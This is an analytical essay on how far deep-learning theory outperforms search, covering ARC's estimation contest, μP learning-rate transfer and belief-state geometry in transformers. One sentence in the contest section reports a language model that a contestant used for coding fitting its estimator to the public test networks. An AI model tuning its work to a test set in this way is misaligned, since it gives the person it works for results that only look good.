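The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then offered prizes to anyone who could improve on its algorithms by any method. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) allowed sampling and encouraged contestants to use language models. It also predicted that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely.

AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, counts each program's arithmetic and stops it from exceeding a fixed limit. The score is the squared error multiplied by the share of the limit used. That share has a minimum, so that inaccurate programs can't win by doing very little arithmetic. Prizes for the best score depend on a final run with new networks, so the public standings are provisional, but contestants have little reason to fit their programs to the public test cases.

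Phase 1 used networks of width 256 with 32 layers, four times as deep as in the warm-up round. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The contestant jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, surveyed the published descriptions of entries with the help of a language model. These are some of the public scores:

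| Method | Score in units of 10⁻⁷ (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Estimator trained on about 500,000 networks | 19.5 |
| New version of cumulant propagation | 16.5 |
| Plain sampling | 6.5 |
| Designed inputs, with a correction from cumulants | 0.9 |
| Leading entry, method unpublished | 0.2 |

The designed inputs are a fixed set of points that cover a high-dimensional sphere very evenly. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry built on such points that scored 4.2 times better than the plain sampling reference. The points come from mathematics rather than from a theory of neural networks, since the same set would also work for estimating many other averages.

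Contestants later offered some theory of why the points suit networks. jamesrahenry describes a proof that, for idealized very wide networks, no fixed set of the same size with non-negative weights could do more than about 0.02 per cent better. The contestant proved this after submitting the entry, so the theorem explains the entry's success but did not contribute to it.

Cumulant propagation did contribute to one of the best documented entries. A team called Puffi ran designed inputs through the network and used cumulants to estimate what the averages at the ninth layer should be. The difference between these estimates and the averages the inputs produced showed how unrepresentative the inputs were, and the team used it to correct the final answer. This reduced the error by 17.6 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 7.8 to 26.3 per cent. The correction used 90 fitted coefficients,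 so tuning deserves part of the credit.

Automated methods had mixed results. The estimator trained on 500,000 networks did worse than plain sampling, and its central component had almost no effect on its predictions. Language models were more useful for writing code. One contestant used them for the whole project without editing any code by hand, but another found that a model had fitted an estimator to the public test networks.

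The best documented entries therefore combined sampling, existing mathematics, fitted corrections and a lot of trial and error. Nobody outside the leading team knows whether theory, tuning or search produced the leading entry. The published entries are also a selected group. An earlier version of the survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, mentions a contestant who found 864 submissions that scored better than their own, nearly all undocumented.

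ARC's forecast still stands, but mainly because it was about the best possible algorithms, and no contest lasting a few weeks could refute such a claim. A forecast about the winning entry would have been a better test. The defeat of pure cumulant methods fits the weakness that Wu and colleagues had already reported. In a separate experiment, jamesrahenry compared a simple analytic method with plain sampling at a budget of about two samples per unit of width. The two methods roughly tied at width 256 and 32 layers. At width 1,024, the analytic method stayed ahead until at least 48 layers. The contest budget was far larger than the one in this experiment, enough for about 65,000 runs of the network, and sampling keeps improving as the budget grows.

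For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep. AIcrowd said this was to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. L/n falls from 1/8 to 1/64, so if the conjecture about depth is right, the squared error of a third-order method should fall by a factor of 8³, or 512. The budget still allows about 65,000 runs, so the error of plain sampling stays the same relative to the variance.

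Changing the networks after seeing which methods did well would be a serious fault in a neutral test of theory against sampling. It is more defensible in a test of the theory's claim about width and depth, which ARC published before the contest. A win for cumulants in Phase 2 would support that claim but wouldn't reverse the result on deeper networks. At least one Phase 2 entry moved toward cumulants. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an estimator that gives three-quarters of the weight to a form of covariance propagation and one-quarter to sampling.

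The contest also shows why a baseline that needs no judgement is useful. ARC's rule of thumb is that mechanistic methods avoid random and pseudorandom sampling, though ARC admits that the rule isn't entirely correct. A method that uses a fixed set of designed inputs could pass, even though it still runs examples through the network and treats them as representative. Its scores are valid whether or not it counts as mechanistic.

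The Alignment Research Center (ARC) applies its preference for theory only to a separate prize. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour new mechanistic ideas over heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and code that nobody can decipher. ARC awards this prize at its own discretion but has no discretion over the prizes for the best score.

Plain sampling was a good minimum standard because it gives a number to beat at every budget, but it was not the strongest method to compare against. Puffi's entry scored about seven times better, so a theory that only matches plain sampling on such networks is still well behind Puffi's entry.

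### From random networks to trained ones

ARC's safety argument is about trained models, where the evidence is much thinner. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, had already compared two methods on small trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects the estimate for having favoured them. Activation extrapolation runs ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to the scores the model computes for possible outputs, and extends it to cases too rare to observe. Both beat plain sampling, but importance sampling, the search method, did better.

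Cumulant propagation has had less success when training is involved. Wu and colleagues used it to train a small network to imitate a larger random one, adjusting the weights to reduce the error it estimated instead of the error measured on samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the algorithm's guarantees cover random weights and not partly trained ones.

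Training can break the assumption that makes the method accurate. In a random network, the low-order cumulants carry most of the information, so the algorithm can safely drop the rest. ARC points out that this may not be true even when training changes only the last layer of a two-layer network and leaves the first random. ARC proposes a different method for that case, but had made only partial progress with it by the end of 2025.

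Wu and colleagues suggest splitting a trained network's weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a random part that could still be described with cumulants. Separating the two would probably require a record of the training. They conjecture that, given such a record, a mechanistic method can match any other way of estimating an average. If so, one could, for example, estimate how often one chess program beats another without playing any games.

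The proofs and experiments use normally distributed inputs, for which the starting cumulants are known exactly. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of requests people send to a language model, only examples. An estimator for a deployed model would have to learn about its inputs from those examples, so it could still have some of sampling's limits on rare events even if the theory of the network were perfect.

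## Does the best-known practical success of deep learning theory pass these tests?

The Alignment Research Center's algorithms have beaten sampling mostly on networks that nobody would deploy. Maximal update parametrization (μP) is a better test of whether theory helps engineers, because companies have trained large language models with it and other researchers have tried to replace it with fitted rules. It helps engineers choose a learning rate for a network that is too expensive to train more than once. They can tune a small network cheaply, but the best learning rate usually changes with width, the number of values each layer passes to the next. μP adjusts the settings so that a rate tuned on a narrow network should also suit a wide one.

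### Deriving the rule

*Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer in Practice* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) gives a derivation that needs only one layer. Each output of the layer is a sum of C terms, where C is the width and each term is an input times a weight. Suppose the inputs are all about 1 in size.

Before training, the weights are random and unrelated to the inputs. About half the products are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel and their sum grows only as √C. The sum is about 16 times the size of a typical weight at a width of 256, and about 64 times at 4,096. Engineers therefore already made the initial weights smaller in wider networks, in proportion to 1/√C.

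The changes that training makes to the weights add up differently. The slope for each weight is proportional to its input, so a step on a single example changes each weight in proportion to that input. When these changes are multiplied by the same inputs, the products all have the same sign, so they don't cancel and their sum grows in proportion to C.

Most engineers train language models with Adam, a version of gradient descent that moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η, however steep the slope. One step therefore changes the output by an amount proportional to η × C. To keep this constant when the width grows m-fold, we have to divide the learning rate by m:

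η for the wide network = η for the narrow network / m.

Suppose the best learning rate at width 256 is 0.008. At width 4,096, m is 4,096/256 = 16, so the rate should be 0.008/16 = 0.0005. Keeping it at 0.008 would make each step change the outputs 16 times as much, which can make training diverge.

The result depends on the assumption that the changes line up with the inputs. If the changes were unrelated to the inputs, they would partly cancel, as the initial weights do, and their effect would grow as η × √C. The right rate at width 4,096 would then be 0.008/4, or 0.002. The two assumptions give rates that differ by a factor of four, so experiments can show which is correct.

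Some layers need a different rule. The first layer of a language model looks up a list of numbers for each token and doesn't sum across the width, so its learning rate should stay the same as the network gets wider. If an engineer lowered the rate for the whole network, the first layer of a very wide network would hardly learn. The full version of μP also reduces the initial weights of the last layer and the scores that attention heads use to select tokens.

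### Was it a prediction?

Greg Yang and Edward Hu published μP in 2021, having developed it while studying infinitely wide networks. Simon and colleagues explain that the sensible ways of scaling the settings with width lead to one of two limits. The features inside the network stay frozen during training in one limit and continue to change in the other, which μP produces. Yang and Hu's rule covered only plain gradient descent. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to Adam and proposed tuning a small network and copying its settings to a large one.

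The theory therefore came before the large experiments, and the exponent of 1 in the rule came from a derivation, not a sweep. This is a strength, because engineers could apply μP to networks that nobody had yet trained.

In the largest experiment, Greg Yang and colleagues tuned a network with a width of 256 and about 40 million weights, then copied its settings to a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with a width of 4,096 and 6.7 billion weights. The whole search used 7 per cent as much compute as training the large model once. The large model reached a loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a model they trained with GPT-3's original settings.

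The researchers reported two flaws in this comparison. The baseline used a different type of attention by mistake, and the μP model used more precise arithmetic because it kept diverging at lower precision. The comparison also didn't show that the copied settings were the best for the large model, since nobody swept the settings at that size.

Lingle (2024), in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, ran that missing sweep. Lingle, an independent researcher, trained networks with 2 million to 10 billion weights at three base rates. The base rate is the learning rate at width 128, which μP then divides by m for most layers of a wider network. If μP is right, the best base rate should be the same at every width. The losses were:

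| Weights in the network | Base rate 1/256 | Base rate 1/64 | Base rate 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 3.791 | 3.766 | 3.814 |
| 40 million | 3.016 | 2.983 | 3.004 |
| 600 million | 2.513 | 2.459 | 2.466 |
| 10 billion | 2.238 | 2.167 | 2.169 |

The middle rate was best every time, so an engineer who tuned the smallest network would have found a good rate for one with about 4,000 times as many weights. But the gap between the last two columns shrinks as the networks grow, which suggests that the best rate drifts upwards. Lingle also saw a slight drift when he tested rates only a factor of two apart.

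We can estimate the drift by drawing a parabola through each row, though only roughly, because each row has just three losses. The parabola's lowest point is at a base rate about 2.4 times higher for the largest network than for the smallest. Under μP this factor should be 1. If the changes to the weights were unrelated to the inputs, it should be √64, or 8, because the largest network is 64 times wider than the smallest. The result falls between the two predictions, somewhat nearer to μP's. μP's error hardly matters in practice, since keeping the middle rate for the largest network raises its loss by less than 0.01.

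Lingle also varied the network's design and training method in more than a dozen ways. Transfer worked in most cases but failed with three common choices: trainable scaling factors in the normalization layers, the usual attention scale, and the usual form of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The attention-scale failure disappeared with more precise arithmetic and averaging over several runs, so it may be weak evidence about the theory. The failure with weight decay turned out to be more important.

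μP does well as a prediction, then. It came first, had no exponent to adjust, and passed an independent test over a huge range of sizes. The test was not exact enough to show that the derivation is right, because rates a factor of four apart can hide a moderate error.

### How good were the baselines?

*Tensor Programs V* includes a comparison that meets most of the standards for fairness. Greg Yang and colleagues compared two ways of tuning a translation model with 40 million weights, using the same amount of computing for each. In one, they tried 5 random settings on the full model. In the other, they tried 64 settings on a model a quarter as wide and used μP to copy the best one to the full model. They repeated each search 25 times. The median search scored 35.33 with μP and 35.00 without it, on a scale where higher is better. μP was also more reliable, with a 25th-percentile score of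 35.27, compared with 33.62 without it.

However, the default settings of the software they used scored 35.40, slightly better than the median μP search. Other people had presumably tuned those settings heavily. μP therefore saved little work on a model the community had already tuned, and would save more on a new one.

The weak baseline was naive transfer, which copies the small model's settings to the large one without adjusting them for width, and training diverged every time. A competent engineer who knew that the best learning rate changes with width would have tuned several small models and extrapolated the trend. *Tensor Programs V* does not report a comparison with that method.

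Lingle's sweeps of ordinary networks, which used a single learning rate for all their weights, suggest how well trial and error might have worked. The best rate was 1/64 at width 128, 1/256 at width 512 and 1/1,024 at width 2,048. Plotting these three points would have shown that the best rate is inversely proportional to width, which is the rule μP gives for most layers. The last point is less certain because 1/1,024 was the lowest rate Lingle tried. The ordinary networks also had higher losses than the μP networks, but the two differed in several ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the learning rates.

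Researchers had fitted such trends before μP. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a formula for the learning rate:

η = 0.003239 − 0.0001395 × log N,

where N is the number of weights. It gives a rate of zero at about 12 billion weights and a negative rate beyond that, so it could not have guided the training of much larger models. Still, it shows that engineers were already looking for a rule when Yang and Hu found theirs.

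The most thorough fitted rule is Step Law, which Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) published in *Predictable Scale*. They trained 3,700 language models, using nearly a million hours on high-end graphics chips at a cost of more than $1 million. Their formulas are

η = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^(0.307)

B = 0.58 × D^(0.571),

where D is the number of training tokens and B is the batch size, the number of tokens the model processes in each step. To test them, Li and colleagues held out a model with 1 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens. The formulas' settings gave a loss only 0.09 per cent above the best of 120 combinations they tried. The 2020 formula was about ten times further off.

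Step Law gives a learning rate for any amount of data, which μP does not, and engineers can use it without tuning a small model first. But Li and colleagues compared it only with other fitted formulas in that test, which therefore doesn't show it beats μP. They also say deriving their formulas from first principles might make them more reliable outside the range they measured.

Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared a fitted rule with μP in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* They used mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. They fitted their rule to models with 550 million to 3 billion weights, then used it for models with 4 and 12 billion weights, each trained on 500 billion tokens. For the μP models, they copied settings from a model with 2 billion weights. The fitted rule did better at both sizes. After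 a final phase of training on high-quality data, the 4-billion-weight model scored 43.5 per cent with the fitted rule and 42.2 per cent with μP on an English test of general knowledge. On a Chinese test, it scored 42.8 per cent with the fitted rule and 40.6 per cent with μP.

The fitted rule does not seem to have had a larger search budget than μP. If we estimate compute by multiplying each model's size by the amount of its training data, and assume that Zhou and colleagues tried every learning rate they list, the two searches used about the same amount. If they tried every combination of learning rate and initial weights for μP, the μP search used more than three times as much compute as the search for the fitted rule.

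But the comparison tests more than μP's rule for width. If the number of weights grows as the square of the width, going from 2 to 4 billion weights increases the width only about 1.4-fold. The training data also grows, from 200 billion tokens in the μP search to 500 billion. According to the fitted formula, the extra weights should lower the best rate by 14 per cent and the extra data by 27 per cent. The μP models therefore depended heavily on an additional rule for longer training, which Zhou and colleagues took from other researchers. Their result is good evidence that a fitted rule can beat a package of transfer rules, but weaker evidence that dividing by m is wrong.

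They also found that ordinary networks now need μP less. μP is supposed to stop the attention scores from growing out of control as networks get wider. In their ordinary models, QK-Norm kept the scores under control by normalizing the quantities from which they are computed. When they left QK-Norm out of the calculation, the growth reappeared. So the problem μP was meant to fix was real in older designs, but engineers have since found another remedy. Tuning the learning rates of different parts of the network separately also brought almost no improvement.

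### Where fitted rules fail

The fitted rules can't all work in every case, because they disagree about whether more data calls for a higher or lower learning rate. With ten times as much data, Step Law doubles the rate, whereas the rule of Zhou and colleagues cuts it by more than half. If the fitted rules always worked, μP would deserve little counterfactual credit from the moment they became available.

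Theory may help explain this disagreement. Step Law increases the batch size as the data grow, while Zhou and colleagues kept it fixed. Simon and colleagues describe a theoretical argument that with optimizers like Adam, the learning rate should grow as the square root of the batch size. Step Law's batch size grows as D^(0.571), so this effect alone should make its learning rate grow as D^(0.286), which accounts for nearly all of the 0.307 exponent in its formula. The rest of the disagreement may come from the schedule, since Step Law assumes that the learning rate falls almost to zero by the end of training, while Zhou and colleagues kept it constant for most of the run. An engineer who applied either formula in the other's setting would get the wrong learning rate.

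Fitted rules can also fail at sizes nobody measured. Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*, tested models with 255,000 to 2 million weights, far below the 59 million where Step Law's range begins. The learning rate Step Law predicted was 2.4 to 6.6 times too high, and typically four times. A formula of the same kind fitted their results, but with different constants. They also used simpler text and a smaller vocabulary than Li and colleagues, so size may not be the only cause.

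This only partly favors μP. Its rule gives just the ratio between the best learning rates for two widths, so it can't predict the best rate for a small model. The engineer has to measure that rate first, which takes more compute than using a formula but avoids this kind of error.

Problems also appear at larger sizes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, trained models with 22 million to 707 million weights and found that the best learning rate for the larger runs was higher than the trend from smaller ones implied. The trend became much straighter when they used the effective learning rate instead, which measures how much each step changes the weights' direction, ignoring their overall size. This makes sense because normalization layers cancel the effect of multiplying most groups of weights by a constant.

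The change greatly reduced the computing needed for extrapolation. In one test, the runs for fitting the trend used 13 per cent as much computing as the final run. The ordinary trend then gave a rate so far off that the final model would have needed 17 per cent more computing to reach the best loss. Using the effective rate reduced that to 1.2 per cent. The advantage shrank when the fitting runs used more computing. Zaiwen Yang and colleagues were fitting curves, but they used a theoretical argument to choose which quantity to fit, so their method is not a baseline entirely free of theory.

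The same is true of another apparent rival to μP. *Tensor Programs V* argues that μP should be the only parametrization that allows settings to transfer across widths. In *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) derived learning rates for each layer under several parametrizations, including the standard one. Kosson and colleagues report that in those experiments, the standard parametrization with these rates worked at least as well as μP.

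This counts against the claim that μP is unique, at least at practical widths. It doesn't favor search over theory, because Everett and colleagues derived their exponents from the same kind of argument about alignment. The alignment they measured was intermediate and changed a great deal during training, so they tested the learning rates for both full alignment and no alignment.

### The recipe works, but for another reason

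Kosson and colleagues trained language models and measured how strongly the weights and their updates lined up with the inputs. The measurements matched μP's assumptions at the start of training but soon stopped matching them. The learning rate still transferred well between widths throughout training.

They trace most of this success to weight decay, which in its usual version shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ after each step, where λ is a number the engineer chooses. The steps themselves tend to make the weights larger, and eventually this growth balances the decay. From then on, each step changes the weights by a fraction of their size proportional to √(ηλ).

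Suppose the weight decay coefficient λ is 0.1 and μP lowers the learning rate η from 0.008 to 0.0005 for a network 16 times as wide. With the usual weight decay, ηλ also falls 16-fold, so each step eventually changes the weights by a quarter of the fraction it did in the narrow network. μP prescribes this, but the learning rate then transfers poorly on long runs. Independent weight decay raises λ to 1.6, which keeps ηλ the same. The learning rate then transfers well, even though each step eventually changes the weights by the same fraction in both networks, which contradicts μP.

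Early in training, wide networks need smaller steps because the changes to the weights line up with the inputs much better than the weights themselves do, and this gap is larger in wide networks. Later, the changes and the weights line up with the inputs about equally well at every width. The same fractional change in the weights then produces the same fractional change in the outputs, so wide networks no longer need smaller steps.

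The advantage disappears partly because of large batches. μP's derivation is for a training step on one example, where each weight's change follows that example's input. In practice the change is an average over B tokens. Each token's own contribution lines up perfectly with its input, but the other B − 1 contributions add interference. If the tokens are unrelated, the interference is about √(B/C) times as large as the token's own contribution, where C is the number of inputs to the layer. Kosson and colleagues used batches of about a million tokens and layers with at most 6,144 inputs, so the interference would be at least about 13 times as large. μP's assumption holds at the start of training because the tokens then push the weights in similar directions. The theory of infinitely wide networks misses this effect because it lets the width grow without limit while the batch size stays fixed.

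If μP's smaller steps are right only at the start, they act as a form of warmup, the common practice of beginning with a low learning rate and raising it. In a simplified model with a constant learning rate, μP with independent weight decay multiplies the size of the steps by

s = 1 / √(1 + (m² − 1)(1 − ηλ)^(2t))

after t steps. For m = 16, this factor starts at 1/16 and rises towards 1. If ηλ is 0.0004, it reaches one half after about 5,600 steps, although real networks got there sooner than the model predicts.

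Kosson and colleagues then removed μP's scaling and tried to get the same benefit from warmup alone. The usual linear warmup was not enough, even when it lasted half of training. A warmup that began at 1/m and rose exponentially worked nearly as well as μP, though it could need tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. Image-recognition networks needed no extra warmup.

So warmup can largely replace μP, but the best substitutes still start at 1/m, the factor in μP's derivation. The experiments used the simpler version of μP from Everett and colleagues, which leaves out the special treatment of the last layer and attention, so they did not test what those parts contribute.

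The findings also complicate the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, in which μP did worse. They say they changed weight decay in proportion to the learning rate. Taken literally, this would lower the weight decay coefficient λ as the network gets wider, whereas good transfer requires raising it. They cite work that recommends raising it, so the sentence may just be badly worded. If they did lower it, they put μP at a disadvantage.

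### What credit survives a wrong explanation?

People once drained marshes because they believed that bad air caused malaria. Draining them made malaria less common, because the mosquitoes that carry it breed in standing water. The theory of bad air deserves counterfactual credit if nobody would otherwise have drained the marshes. But the success was poor evidence for the theory, because draining marshes would have worked whether or not the air was harmful.

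μP keeps its counterfactual credit in the same way. An engineer who avoided full-size trials in 2022 saved the same amount of money whatever the reason for the transfer. Kosson and colleagues list several language models whose developers used variants of μP, including models from Cerebras, Cohere and the Falcon team, and say that configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest it too. Adoption doesn't show how much each developer saved, and it was sometimes partial. Lingle notes that Cerebras used μP only for models with up to 2.7 billion weights, although its largest had 13 billion.

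The more accurate fitted rules appeared in 2024 and 2025, so μP probably preceded them by two or three years. The lead may have been shorter if a company fitted such a rule privately, or longer if work on μP encouraged others to study the problem. μP now offers much less benefit to engineers who have a suitable fitted rule and a design with QK-Norm.

The evidence supports some parts of μP's derivation better than others. The derivation aims to make each training step change a layer's outputs by a similar amount at every width. Measurements by Kosson and colleagues support this aim, since the learning rate transferred well when the relative changes matched across widths and badly when they didn't. The alignment assumption is correct at the start of training but wrong for most of the rest. μP still differs from the bad-air theory, which had no part comparable to this aim that survived.

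Successful transfer is therefore weak evidence for the alignment assumption, because transfer also happens when the assumption fails. The result with the usual weight decay is evidence against the assumption, because the learning rate transfers worse even though the steps follow μP's prescription late into training.

Defenders can fairly reply that no experiment on a network 2,048 values wide could refute a theorem about infinitely wide ones. The measurements refute only the claim that the theorem explains why μP works in practice, and its supporters never considered that explanation complete. *Tensor Programs V* calls the usefulness of transfer a theoretical puzzle. For transfer to be useful, the small network must be wide enough to have nearly the same best settings as the large one but still perform clearly worse, or there would be no reason to train the large one. Greg Yang and colleagues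 could not explain why such a width exists. Simon and colleagues cite later evidence that a few statistics of the network settle quickly as width increases and roughly determine the best settings.

Kosson and colleagues call μP with independent weight decay "perfectly valid and practical" and hope their results will give engineers more confidence in it.

A wrong explanation can still cause practical problems, because it misleads people about when the recipe will work. An engineer who trusts the alignment assumption has no reason to change the usual weight decay, the default in PyTorch, and may lose the benefit of μP on a long run. The engineer might also apply the rule to a newer optimizer such as Muon, which can keep the alignment low and constant throughout training, according to Kosson and colleagues.

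But μP's derivation made its mistake easier to find. It relies on an explicit assumption about alignment, which anyone can measure, so researchers could discover when the assumption fails and which settings make up for it. When Step Law's learning rate was four times too high for very small models, Romanyukov and colleagues could fit new constants, but they couldn't find out why by checking the formula's assumptions about training, because it had none.

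## How can anyone tell whether a theory told researchers where to look?

μP gave engineers a better value for a setting they were already tuning. The case for guidance is strongest when a theory leads researchers to a measurement that nobody would otherwise have thought of making. A search can only try candidates that somebody has put on a list, and it needs a way to recognise success. If the theory supplies both, a comparison with a search over the same list understates what the theory did, because without it there would have been no list.

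With hindsight, someone can usually name a theory that would have recommended whichever measurement worked. We therefore need to measure how much searching the theory saved, and we need evidence that the researchers followed it.

### Search saved

Suppose a theory narrows a list of equally likely candidates. The search it saves, in bits, is

bits saved = log₂(candidates before / candidates after).

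One bit halves the list, so a theory that picks one structure out of 1,024 saves 10 bits.

The value of those 10 bits depends on how long each trial takes. Someone who tries the candidates in random order needs about 512 trials on average. If each takes a month, the theory saves nearly 43 years. If a script tests one candidate every ten seconds, the theory saves about 85 minutes, which is less time than most people would need to learn it.

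A theory that often points to the wrong place can still save time. Suppose it narrows the 1,024 candidates to 32, and the researchers try those first. They need 16.5 trials on average if the right one is among the 32, and 528.5 if it isn't. Even if the theory is right only one time in ten, the average falls to about 477, from 512.5 without the theory. If each trial takes a month, that saves almost three years. The theory reduces the average as long as it is right more than one time in 32, which is how often 32 candidates picked at random would include the right one.

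This measure is weak because it depends on how many candidates are on the list. If nobody wrote them down beforehand, a sceptic can count ten where an admirer of the theory counts a million. The best guide to what belongs on the list is what comparable researchers were trying at the time.

### Evidence that resists rewriting

In a 1963 talk, the biologist Peter Medawar argued that scientific papers misrepresent the thinking that led to the work. An introduction that begins with a theory is therefore poor evidence that the research began with it. The table lists better kinds of evidence, ranked by how hard each would be to rewrite after the result was known.

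| Evidence | What protects it | What it can still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Teams working with and without the theory | Both teams commit to their results before anyone compares them | One team may simply be better, unless chance decides who gets the theory |
| Dated proposals held by a funder or public archive | The researchers cannot change them | Other proposals that led nowhere |
| Measurements that make no sense without the theory | The published experiment depends on them | Other measurements the researchers tried and dropped |
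| Research logs | Automatic time stamps | Researchers choose what to record and what to show |

Recollections come last, although one that embarrasses the person telling it deserves more trust than one that flatters them.

The ranking is based only on how hard each kind of record is to rewrite. Logs rank below proposals, but they often contain more information about why someone ran an experiment. A dated proposal shows that the idea came before the result, but it may not show whether the theory suggested the idea.

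### A fractal inside a transformer

Computational mechanics is a branch of physics that studies how well anyone can predict a random process. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues used it to predict a shape in a transformer's activations.

Their main example is a process called Mess3, a hidden machine with three states, A, B and C. At each step, the machine stays in its state with a probability of 90 per cent and moves to each of the others with a probability of 5 per cent. It then prints the letter of its current state 85 per cent of the time, and each of the other letters 7.5 per cent of the time. An observer sees only the letters and has to work out which state the machine is in. Bayes' rule gives the best possible belief:

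new belief in a state ∝ chance of being there after the move × chance that this state prints the letter.

The observer starts with a belief of one third in each of the three states. After an A, the beliefs become 85, 7.5 and 7.5 per cent. A second A changes them to 97.5, 1.3 and 1.3 per cent, while a B after the first A changes them to 35.5, 59.3 and 5.2 per cent.

The three beliefs add up to 100 per cent, so each set of beliefs is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Each new letter squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted copy nearer one corner. The next letter does the same to that copy, so the possible beliefs form a fractal of copies within copies. The machine's probabilities determine its exact shape.

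Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next letter, without giving it any information about states or beliefs. For every possible input of up to ten letters, they recorded the network's 64 final-layer activations and calculated the correct belief. They used linear regression to find the two-dimensional projection of the activations that best matched the beliefs. In this projection, the activations formed the predicted fractal.

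The regression was fitted to the correct position of every point, but it could not have drawn just any picture, because it had only about 130 adjustable numbers for more than 88,000 distinct inputs. Shai and colleagues also ran several controls. The fractal was missing early in training and emerged gradually. A regression fitted to 20 per cent of the data also worked on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point in the centre of the triangle.

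These controls don't rule out the possibility that the network stored only the probabilities for the next letter. In Mess3, each belief corresponds to a different set of those probabilities, so such a network could produce the same fractal. A better test uses a process that outputs two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 otherwise. It has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between next-bit predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). The network was keeping information that is useful only for later predictions, as the theory implies.

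However, this match appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all the layers. The theory requires a perfect predictor to keep the information, but doesn't specify where, or require that a linear regression can read it. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves this task perfectly without storing the beliefs linearly. The researchers therefore learned what to look for from computational mechanics, but their expectation that a linear probe would find it came from ordinary interpretability research.

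### Would anyone have found it without the theory?

The evidence that theory guided this work is good. Researchers would have no reason to regress activations on an ideal observer's beliefs unless someone had already thought of those beliefs. The work's ingredients also predate it. In AXRP's *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (2024), a podcast interview, Riechers traces the central claim to a 2001 paper, which implies that predicting the next token as well as possible requires predicting the whole future as well as possible. Sarah Marzen and James Crutchfield described Mess3 in 2017.

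The team announced the result in April 2024 in a LessWrong post, also titled *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. The post calls the prediction a priori and explains that they chose Mess3 because its fractal would make the test demanding. The prediction and result were published together, so we have only the team's word that the prediction came first. A grant had paid for the early work, so a dated application may exist, and it would be stronger evidence. In a later review of the post, Shai recalls that he had followed computational mechanics for a decade as a neuroscientist but "could never figure out how to get it to do anything useful". This is a recollection, but not a boastful one, and it supports the view that the theory came before the experiment.

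It is harder to judge whether researchers would have found the result without the theory. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, asked what the theory adds to Bayesian statistics, and Riechers answered that it specifies what to form beliefs about. But statisticians had been calculating beliefs about hidden states for decades, and interpretability researchers had already used probes to find the state of the board in a network trained on the game Othello. Shai and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper whose authors trained transformers to output such beliefs directly. Someone who knew this work needed only to think of checking whether ordinary training produces the beliefs anyway. The theory may therefore have brought the result forward by only a few years.

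Principal component analysis (PCA), which uses no labels and finds the directions in which activations vary most, would have found the fractal once somebody had trained the network. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, plotted activations along these directions for networks trained on Mess3 and saw the fractal. Simplex (2025), the research organisation that Shai and Riechers founded, points out that this analysis is unsupervised. Because PCA takes minutes, the theory saved little work at that stage. It contributed more by suggesting the training data and explaining the picture.

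People who didn't use the theory were finding shapes too. At about the same time, Joshua Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to show that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. This is the nearest thing to a comparison of teams with and without the theory, but it is a loose one because Engels's team studied real language models and Shai's team studied toy networks. Shai's team, which used the theory, could predict the shape before looking for it.

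### What the theory led to next

One success could be luck, so the follow-up work matters. Piotrowski and colleagues plotted the activations halfway through a layer, just after the attention step, and unexpectedly found a second fractal that differed from the predicted one. They explained afterwards that attention can only add up separate contributions from earlier letters, whereas Bayes' rule combines letters one after another. If x is the chance of moving to each of the other states, a letter's contribution should shrink to 1 − 3x of its previous size with every step back.

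This explanation then led to a new experiment. When x is above 1/3, the factor is negative, so the contributions should alternate between positive and negative. The weights in an attention head can't be negative, so one head should fail where two succeed. Piotrowski and colleagues found exactly this. This is a clear example of a theory guiding researchers, although they could have replaced that guidance with only twenty small training runs by trying ten values of x with one head and with two.

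In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues combined five hidden machines into one stream of tokens. A network that tracked every combination of their states would need 242 dimensions, but one that tracked each machine separately would need only 10. In the trained network, 11 dimensions held 95 per cent of the variation, whereas tracking every combination would have taken 135. Their main network had a width of 120, so it had no room for all the combinations, but a network with a width of 480 gave similar results. Anyone could have counted the dimensions with PCA, but they would have needed the theory to know that 11 was close to the number expected if the network tracked each machine separately.

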